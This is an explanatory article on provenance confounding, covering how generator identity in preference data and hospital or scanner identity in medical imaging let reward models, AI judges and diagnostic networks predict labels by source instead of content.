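# Provenance confounding in preference data and lessons from multi-site medical imaging

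## Preference data, reward models and confounding by source

Provenance confounding is a flaw in machine-learning training data in which the source of an item, such as the AI system that wrote an answer or the hospital that took an X-ray, is correlated with the label people gave the item. A model can then predict the label by recognising the source, and its score on a test with the same flaw will look like good judgement. Medical researchers encountered the problem when they moved diagnostic models from one hospital to another. It also affects preference data, the large collections of comparisons between answers that developers use to train and test the language models behind chatbots.

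Developers collect comparisons because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good, while most people can say which of two answers they like better. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred response. Developers fit a reward model to many such pairs. The model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the response's quality. Developers use this score to steer the training of a language model or to rank finished models. An AI judge, which is a language model instructed to compare or grade responses, does a similar job without being fitted to preference pairs.

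### Collecting and labelling pairs

Community Alignment is a preference dataset from Meta labelled by people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired annotators through a data-labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Each annotator saw a prompt with four candidate responses, picked one, and continued the conversation for two to four turns, writing every prompt after the first. The researchers checked quality with a training phase, attention tests and audits of the annotators' written explanations. In total, 3,603 people made 233,319 comparisons. Each choice among four responses yields three preference pairs, because the chosen response is preferred to each of the other three. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, got about 137,000 pairs this way from 45,800 turns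 of the English portion.

Some projects ask annotators for more than a choice. For the image-and-text data in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two outputs and rated them on a seven-point scale. Other projects replace human annotators with an AI judge or a fixed rule. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common heuristic of labelling the stronger model's response as preferred before anyone has read it.

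### From comparisons to a score

The usual way to turn pairs into scores goes back to a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each competitor has a hidden strength, a positive number, and the chance that one beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the version for language models, which writes each strength as $e^r$ so that the score $r$ can take any value:

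$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If $y_1$ scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if $y_1$ scores two points higher, it is 88%.

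To fit the model, developers start from a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number. They run both responses of a pair through it and compute the loss, a measure of how badly the scores fit the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The subscripts stand for the chosen and rejected responses. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores tie, and 2.13 if the chosen response scores two points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

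Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, and this matters a good deal for what follows. Suppose a reward model has learned to give every response from one generator (an AI system that writes responses) a fixed bonus $b$ on top of a quality score $q$. The difference then becomes

$$\big(q(x,y_1) - q(x,y_2)\big) + \big(b_{g(y_1)} - b_{g(y_2)}\big)$$

where $g(y)$ is the generator that wrote $y$. In a same-source pair, with both responses from one generator, the bonuses cancel. In a cross-source pair they do not, and the loss is the same whether the winning margin came from quality or from the bonus.

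### How source enters the data

Whether the bonuses cancel therefore depends on which generators wrote the responses. Developers can draw responses from a pool of many generators. UltraFeedback, by Wang and colleagues' account, takes responses from four of 17 models for each prompt, so any two responses to a prompt form a cross-source pair. Pools add variety, but they also pair strong generators with weak ones, which gives each generator a track record. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this record the source prior and defines it as the share of a generator's responses that won. A source-only predictor compares the two generators' priors and picks the response from the generator with the higher one, without seeing the text.

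In other datasets, the source determines the label. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts in Dolci Think DPO for which the chosen response always came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one always came from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. DPO stands for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The developers used these pairs because training their own model further to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse, whereas contrasting those answers with bad ones helped. For the smaller version of Olmo 3, the contrast raised the average over ten benchmarks from 70.1 to 72.7. The method comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which describes building 264,806 pairs from two small Qwen models and reading through a sample. The larger model gave more detail on questions of knowledge, and it sometimes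 wrote out its reasoning where a short answer would do, while the smaller one just answered. These differences are partly in quality and partly in style, and the label rewards both.

The remaining option is to take several samples from one model. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes a popular automatic version, in which one samples perhaps five responses to a prompt, scores them with an existing reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. Community Alignment uses human labels instead, and all four candidates in a turn come from the same model. In the opening turn, however, the model wrote three of the four together, under an instruction to make them diverse, and the fourth was its default answer. A reward model could in principle learn to tell the default answer from the others, even though the same model generated all four.

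Real datasets also mix these designs. In PRISM, an earlier collection of human preferences, users saw responses from a pool of 21 models in the first turn of a conversation and two responses from a single model in each later turn. Going by the counts in Verhoeven and colleagues, at least two thirds of PRISM's roughly 58,000 pairs come from first turns.

### Confounding and shortcuts

Confounding occurs when two things are correlated because a third influences both, even if neither causes the other. In preference data the confounder is often the generator, which determines how correct a response is, how long it is, whether it uses bullet points and how it opens. If the generator that is correct more often also uses more bullet points, and correct responses win, then bullet points will predict winning even if no annotator cares about them. Provenance confounding occurs when source and label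 are associated closely enough for a model to predict the label without judging the content.

A shortcut is a feature that a model can use to predict the label in the collected data, even though the label is meant to measure something else. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia patients than another, a model trained on X-rays from both can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the pneumonia.

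Reward models do not normally receive the generator's name, so the shortcut has to run through something visible in the text. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single habit gives away when one fixed generator always wins. Let $p_c$ be the share of the winner's responses that show the habit and $p_r$ the share of the loser's. A predictor that picks the response with the habit, and tosses a coin when both or neither have it, is right with probability

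$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the winning generator uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the losing one in 20%, a predictor that looks only at bullet points has 75% accuracy. If the loser uses them more often, the predictor picks the response without them. Collecting more pairs from the same two generators doesn't change this, because the gap is a difference between the generators. Bullet points can still predict the winner when the average gap is zero. For example, one generator may use more of them than the other in mathematics and fewer in programming, and a model that can tell the two subjects apart can use the difference in each.

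When responses come from a pool of generators, a habit may mark the winner in one pair and the loser in the next, so the differences between winners and losers tend to average out. Figures from Curci and colleagues suggest how large this effect is for length. The response from Qwen3 4B was longer than that from Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs, while in comparable data from many models, with an AI judge choosing, the winner was longer in 55%. For a pair of OLMo 2 models the figure was 48%, so length does not always predict the label. Pooling also does not remove every association. If better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label however many models contribute.

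### A worked example with two generators

Take 1,000 preference pairs from generators A and B. In 900 of them A faces B, and A wins 720, or 80%. The other 100 are same-source pairs. A source-only predictor picks A whenever A faces B and tosses a coin otherwise. Its expected accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

Now take a model that reads the responses and identifies the winner 70% of the time, whoever wrote them.

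| | All 1,000 pairs | 900 cross-source pairs | 100 same-source pairs | 180 pairs that B won against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only predictor | 77% | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Model that reads content | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The predictor that uses none of the text scores seven points higher overall, but it is wrong on every counter-prior pair (last column), where the generator that usually loses wrote the preferred response.

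The result depends heavily on the mix of same-source and cross-source pairs. If a share $s$ of pairs is cross-source and the favourite wins a share $w$ of those, the source-only predictor scores $sw + (1-s)/2$. With $w$ at 80%, it beats the content reader once more than two thirds of the pairs are cross-source. It would score 100% on Dolci Think DPO, where both shares are 100%, and 50% on Community Alignment. EmoPrefer-V2, a collection of paired descriptions of the emotions in video clips, falls between them. All its pairs are cross-source, and Yang and colleagues found that the generator with the better record won 66% of the pairs they evaluated.

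Like the test score, the training loss favours source over content. A reward model that uses only source minimises its loss by giving A a lead of $\log 4$, about 1.39 points, which corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. Its average loss is then 0.52, compared with 0.61 for the content reader if it puts 70% on its pick every time. Learning both may not fix the problem. When the content reader picks B in a cross-source pair, the odds are 4 to 1 for A from source and 7 to 3 for B from content, which combine to 12 to 7 for A. A model that combined this evidence optimally would score 79% overall and still get all 180 counter-prior pairs wrong. Real reward models measure content more finely than a choice between A and B, so a large enough difference in quality can outweigh 1.39 points, but a small one cannot.

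A reversal similar to the one in the table has occurred outside preference data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of true and fake news stories in which the labels correlate with the stories' sources. A transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, beat a simple word-based model on the ordinary test. But when clues to a story's source no longer predicted its label, the transformer lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks items) as the simple model. Anyone choosing between them by the ordinary test would have picked the worse model for stories from new sources.

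### Four positions

The example does not establish why A wins 80% of the time, and people propose different remedies partly because they disagree about the reason. If A wins because it writes better responses, then A's authorship is legitimate evidence of a response's quality, and a model that ignores the source loses information. Some would still remove whatever identifies the source during training, because they think a reward should depend only on the response itself. Others blame the data and would balance sources during collection, for instance by arranging for two generators to win equally often when compared with each other. Still others would leave the training data unchanged and test models separately by source, reporting accuracy on same-source pairs, counter-prior pairs and generators not used in training.

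## How hospital and scanner identity entered diagnostic models

Medical images usually come with a record of the hospital that produced them, so researchers can train a diagnostic model on images from some hospitals and test it on images from another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, did this with neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. They knew of no earlier study that had tested such networks on another hospital's images.

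### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The researchers gathered 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Much of this gap came from differences between the patients. Most Mount Sinai images were taken with portable machines at the bedsides of patients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while every Indiana image came from an outpatient. Labelling may have widened the gap, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia even when the radiologist's report mentioned it only as a possibility.

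Zech and colleagues trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They set aside a fifth of the patients at each of these hospitals for testing, and also tested the networks on images from Indiana, which none of them had trained on. They scored the networks by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia scores higher than one without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

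A predictor that used only the source of each image, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, had an AUC of 0.861. Judging by the study's test results, Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the test images with pneumonia and 20% of those without it, which gives an AUC of ½ + ½(0.92 − 0.20) = 0.86. The same calculation applies to a single habit in preference data.

| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested in Indiana |
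|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test, well above its AUC at either hospital alone. This is possible because about three quarters of the image pairs used to compute the pooled AUC contained one image from each hospital. The published scores imply that the network ranked about 98% of those pairs correctly, compared with 79% of pairs from the same hospital.

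Some cross-hospital comparisons may be easier, since a very sick inpatient at Mount Sinai looks different from a healthy visitor to NIH. The single-hospital networks, which had no gap between hospitals to learn from, give a rough estimate of this effect. By the same calculation, they ranked 79% (NIH) and 89% (Mount Sinai) of the cross-hospital comparisons correctly. The hospital shortcut probably explains most of the difference between those figures and 98%.

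In Indiana, the pooled network's AUC fell to 0.815. That was still the highest of the three Indiana scores, so pooling did not visibly hurt performance there, but it made the network look much better on the internal test than it was. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia. The pooled network's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

For the shortcut to work, a network must be able to tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained another network only to identify the hospital, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. They then divided each NIH image into 49 regions. On average, the network was at least 95% certain of the hospital from any one of 36 regions alone.

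### Changing only the prevalence

Mount Sinai and NIH differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so these results do not isolate the cause of the inflated score. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates for men and women. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each cohort and tested it on new images from both hospitals and on the Indiana images.

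| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network scored about the same there as in Indiana. As the rates diverged, its score at the training hospitals rose, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, but its Indiana score did not. On a test set with the prevalences of the most unbalanced cohorts, a predictor that used only the hospital of origin would score about 0.76, higher than the 0.739 that the network trained on equal rates achieved by reading the images.

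The Indiana scores in the table are lower for every unbalanced cohort than for the balanced one, which suggests that the networks learned somewhat less about the disease when they could use the shortcut. But with only 39 cases, the confidence intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest score and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort). The experiment is much stronger evidence that the internal gain does not transfer than that the imbalance made the networks worse elsewhere.

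### COVID-19 and complete confounding

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers who wanted to detect the disease in X-rays had few positive images, and many took their positives from one collection and their negatives from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical system of this kind. Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and their negatives came from the NIH collection that Zech and colleagues had used. Source and label matched perfectly, as they do in Dolci Think DPO.

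The networks did very well on new images from the same two collections. DeGrave and colleagues then tested them on images from the Valencia region of Spain (1,596 positive and 96,270 negative before filtering), and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where the three worked, also reports a loss of half in its account of the journal version.

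The researchers also trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting less confounding because the positives and negatives came from one region. Those networks did well on Spanish test images but poorly on the first dataset. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups were collected in different years. These differences were apparently enough for the networks to learn.

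A drop on new data can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues tested the most likely ones. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to learn shortcuts, showed the same drop. The disease might also have looked different in the two datasets, because figures in papers tend to show obvious cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop remained. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek likewise contrasts the limited effect of new architectures with the large effect of changing the data.

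To find out what the networks were using, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows added for publication, the image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a separate network to make negative images resemble positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real disease does, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the image borders.

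Saliency maps are only suggestive, so the researchers edited some images by hand. Swapping the left-right markers between one negative and one positive image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided the odds for the positive image by almost 300. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, and the odds rose about 700-fold. Random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. These results are from individual images and are not averages, but they show that the markers and the patient's position changed the output.

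### Pathology models from 2024 to 2026

Both X-ray studies used networks trained on labelled images from a few hospitals. Pathology has since moved to foundation models, which learn from very large collections of unlabelled images of stained tissue, often from many hospitals. These models convert each small patch of an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and researchers can then train a simple classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labels. The variety in the training data might help a model ignore which hospital an image came from.

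Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine histopathology foundation models in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* and found that none eliminated them. On lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, a linear classifier could identify the hospital from the embedding almost perfectly. On lung cancer tissue from five sites, its accuracy was above 90% for most models. The researchers chose slides of the same organ and disease with similar clinical details, so patient differences probably explain little of this. Adjusting the images to a common stain colour, a standard harmonization method, left accuracy for most models above 97% on the lymph node tissue and above 80% on the lung tissue.

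Kömen and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one with artificial pneumonia cohorts. They trained classifiers to separate tumour from normal tissue, using 30,000 patches from the two Dutch hospitals, half of them tumour. The first hospital supplied half of the tumour patches in the first training set, 67% in the second and 83% in the third. In the fourth, it supplied all of the tumour patches and the second hospital supplied all of the normal ones. The test set was always the reverse of this fourth set, with tumour only from the second hospital and normal tissue only from the first, which makes it the medical counterpart of a test made up entirely of counter-prior pairs.

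Classifiers trained on balanced data were more than 90% accurate. Accuracy dropped noticeably with 83% confounding and fell below chance (50%) with complete confounding, because the classifiers used the hospital even when that meant labelling tumours as normal. Colour adjustment helped in the unbalanced sets but did not raise accuracy above chance in the completely confounded set.

A high accuracy at identifying the hospital shows that the information is in the embedding, and a classifier might still leave it alone. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, asked which kind of information dominates. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and looked up the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings to each one. Their robustness index, summed over all patches, is

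$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

Of the ten foundation models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 had an index of 0.74, lower than its predecessor Phikon's 0.84. Linear classifiers identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with 69% to 83%. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, since a small patch may not contain enough information to identify the cancer type.

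De Jong and colleagues also classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and looked at which neighbours had caused wrong answers. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

The two groups later collaborated on PathoROB, a public benchmark with tissue from 34 medical centres. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD announced in June 2026 that classifiers could identify the centre from the embeddings of 20 models with 88% to 98% accuracy, and that every model had robustness deficits. In one case a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

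A month later, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, published a measure that gives every patch its own score. Let $d_{\text{tissue}}$ be the average distance from a patch to the five nearest patches of the same tissue class from other centres, and $d_{\text{centre}}$ the average distance to the five nearest patches of a different class from the same centre. The score is

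$$\frac{d_{\text{centre}} - d_{\text{tissue}}}{d_{\text{centre}} + d_{\text{tissue}}}$$

The score is positive when tissue matters more than centre and negative when centre matters more. On lymph node images from the Camelyon collection, the median scores of 20 pathology models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and seven were negative. A score of 0.20 means that the misleading patches are 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones. Even the best models had some patches with negative scores, with a share of 9% for GenBio-PathFM and 13% for Virchow2, compared with 99% for Hibou-L.

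Grisi and colleagues then trained simple classifiers while increasing the correlation between centre and tissue class. Models with higher median scores lost less accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 on three benchmarks when the test images came from centres in the training data. It was weaker at new centres, between 0.64 and 0.85, as expected when other differences between centres also affect accuracy.

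In the earlier study by Kömen and colleagues, a linear classifier could identify the hospital more easily from newer models such as Virchow, yet these models were slightly more robust to moderate confounding. The results from Grisi and colleagues help explain this. All 20 models they tested strongly encode both the centre and the tissue class, so good models differ from bad ones in how strongly they encode the centre relative to the tissue. They also included DINOv2, which was trained on ordinary photographs. A classifier that compared nearby DINOv2 embeddings identified the centre with 91% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each centre), against 91% to 100% for the pathology models. A model evidently needs no medical training to pick up the differences between centres.

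### How the source shows in an image

Hospital identity enters a model most obviously through markers. Radiology technicians place a metal letter beside the patient to indicate left or right, and hospitals use different styles. In the study by Zech and colleagues, these letters were among the strongest clues to the hospital. But removing them would not have been enough, since most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

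Hospitals compress, crop and store images differently, and this processing leaves traces across the whole picture. Zech and colleagues found that a network could correctly identify whether each of 6,254 test images came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. They discovered only after looking through the images by hand that the emergency department's were stored with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The two departments also used machines from different manufacturers, Fujifilm and Konica Minolta.

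The effect of the imaging equipment is harder to separate from the rest of a hospital's routine. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) compares five Dutch centres, three of which used the same scanner model while the other two each used a different one. In the embeddings of Phikon-v2, tissue from the first three centres formed a single cluster, and tissue from each of the other two formed its own. That points to the scanner more than to the hospital, although the other two centres may also have prepared their tissue differently. Grisi and colleagues note that a centre label combines scanner, staining and tissue preparation, so measurements that use only this label cannot show how much each contributes.

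Patient mix is different because it can carry real information about disease. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of inpatients with portable X-rays had signs of pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of patients in the emergency department. A network that identifies the ward can therefore use it to estimate the patient's risk without having learned to detect pneumonia, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows the patient's ward.

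Such a shortcut can also survive a test at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so shortcuts may still explain some of the remaining performance on external data. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube and score well wherever doctors treat the condition that way, but miss a patient in the emergency department who has no tube yet.

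## How generator identity enters preference labels and reward models

Generator identity can work as a shortcut, as hospital identity did in medical imaging, only if the text reveals its generator, the labels favour some generators over others, and the reward model or judge learns the association. Researchers have tested all three conditions on EmoPrefer-V2, the collection of emotion descriptions. Most other studies cover one or two.

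### Recognising a generator from its text

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier to identify the generator using 10,000 responses per model, then tested it on the remaining 1,000. The classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For pairs of models, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 99.9%.

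To find out where the signal lies, the researchers altered the responses and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing: 20%) |
|---|---|
| The full response | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
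| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Formatting marks only, with all text masked | 73.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote a response. A logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, helped by habitual phrases such as GPT-4o's "certainly" and "overall" or Claude's "according to the text". But the generator can still be identified after translation into Chinese, which keeps none of the English words, so the models must also differ in what they include.

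Controlling length or formatting may not fix the problem, because a dataset without those differences can still reveal the source of nearly every response. In a separate test with four smaller open models, Sun and colleagues told the generators to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

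Related generators are harder to tell apart. The classifier was 59.8% accurate among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports a similar pattern for pairs of models from the same family. Its best method was 62% accurate at distinguishing the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen and 92% accurate at distinguishing Claude Haiku 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 50% for guessing.

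The signal almost disappears when the responses come from one model. Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer with four different sampling methods (rules for choosing each next word), and the highest accuracy in telling any two methods apart was 59.6%. This supports the idea that same-source pairs contain little that a model could use as a shortcut. But the test did not vary the generator's instructions, so it doesn't cover a dataset like Community Alignment, which mixes default and deliberately diverse answers.

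Fine-tuning can also give a generator the style of its training data. The researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues, and a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' responses apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then fine-tuned two copies of a Qwen model, one on Llama's responses and one on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the copies' responses apart with 98.9% accuracy.

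These classifiers all trained on thousands of labelled examples, but the newest language models need none. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 developers. They showed language models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without listing candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight developers, accuracy was at most 35%. The language models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT, perhaps because Moonshot and Alibaba had trained on the outputs of Claude and GPT.

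A reward model can use generator identity if it can separate the generators that tend to win from those that tend to lose, even if it can't identify each one. Similarities within a model family may be enough for that. But reward models are not trained to recognise sources, so they may leave this information unused, depending on what the labels reward.

### Emotion descriptions: the labels follow the generator

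For each pair in EmoPrefer-V2, an annotator picked the description that better matched the emotions in a video clip, or called the two equal. Yang and colleagues asked how well a judge can do without checking the descriptions against the clip, a step that good judging would presumably require.

Removing 471 ties from the 2,096 pairs left 1,625. Seven generators had written the descriptions, and a simple word-based classifier could identify a description's generator 99.5% of the time. The generators' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Length does not fully explain this range, since the wordiest generator won only 63% of its comparisons.

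The researchers then fitted three logistic regressions. The first received only the lengths of the two descriptions, the second only the names of the two generators, and the third only those lengths and names. For comparison, they fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models as judges. The first judge read only the descriptions, and the second also received video frames and, in most versions, the soundtrack. Neither judge received the generators' names.

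The scores below are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two answers, then averages the results, weighted by how often each answer occurs. On this data, weighted F1 is close to accuracy. A rule that always picks the generator with the better record agrees with 66% of the labels and has a weighted F1 of 64.8.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 counter-prior pairs |
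|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuned judge, 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuned judge that reasons in writing first | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

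On the full set, a predictor given only generator names does about as well as the main fine-tuned judges. Its 95% confidence interval is 63.1 to 67.9, and the best judge's is 65.0 to 69.6. The predictor had an advantage because the judges had to infer the source from style, but this advantage is small because the sources are so easy to recognise. Yang and colleagues also gave the judges a small advantage by keeping each one's best-scoring version.

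The middle column separates source from length by including only pairs whose descriptions differed by less than 15% in length. On these pairs, the length-only predictor dropped to 40.0, while the generator-only predictor barely changed. This test would not have been possible on the first version of the dataset, EmoPrefer-V1, because only one of its 574 pairs had descriptions of similar length. All 574 pairs came from just two generators, and length alone and generator alone both scored 79.7, so nobody could tell from that data which cue a judge was using.

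Two further checks support the idea that the generator's name helps predict preferences. After the researchers shuffled the names at random, the generator-only predictor scored 47.3, about the score expected from ignoring the labels. Swapping the two names in a test pair reversed 45% of the combined predictor's decisions, while swapping the lengths reversed 32%.

### Emotion descriptions: the judges follow the generator too

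Two predictors can score equally for different reasons, so the first column does not establish that the judges relied on source. The counter-prior pairs provide a better test. The trained judges picked the favourite in 63% to 80% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Label noise could account for some of this. Only one annotator labelled each pair in EmoPrefer-V2, and a perfect judge would disagree with any label that annotator got wrong. For noise to explain the whole 80%, about 440 of the 1,625 labels (27%) would have to be wrong, not counting mistakes in the pairs that the favourite won. That is a high error rate, though perhaps not impossible when each label is one person's opinion about emotions.

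The stronger evidence comes from the text-only judge, which could not check the descriptions against the video but scored as well as the judges that had frames and sound (65.6 against 65.3 on the pairs of similar length). Going from 12 frames to 16 did not help on those pairs either. Whatever raised these judges' scores to the mid-60s was in the text, which contains the generator's style and any signs of quality that a reader can notice without the video.

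The judges probably used more than source. If weighted F1 is treated as accuracy, the text-only judge picked the favourite in about 90% of the pairs that the favourite won and 80% of those that it lost. These rates would be expected to be closer if the judge had used only source and chance. But part of the gap could still come from source, because when two generators have similar records, upsets are more common and the source cue is weaker.

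The judge that reasoned in writing before answering followed the prior less often (59% of the time) and scored higher on counter-prior pairs (41.5), but its overall score was lower. Qwen2.5-Omni had seen none of EmoPrefer's labels but still picked the favoured generator's description in 64% of the counter-prior pairs, so either its stylistic preferences match the annotators' or the favoured generators write better descriptions. Yang and colleagues accept that people's preferences may rest on more than style, but claim that a model can reach the current scores without checking either description against the video.

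### Video benchmarks

Benchmarks for video reward models count how often a model agrees with annotators who compared two videos made from the same prompt. In a similar test, *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately the names of the two generators alone predict the annotators' choices on three of these benchmarks. For each pair of videos, its predictor picks the generator that won more of the comparisons between those two generators in the four fifths of the data that don't contain the pair. It uses head-to-head records, whereas the source prior in the emotion study uses each generator's overall record.

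| Benchmark | Generators | Generator names alone | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% (UnifiedReward-2.0-8B) |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% (UnifiedReward-Flex-9B) |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% (VideoScore v1 and v1.1) |

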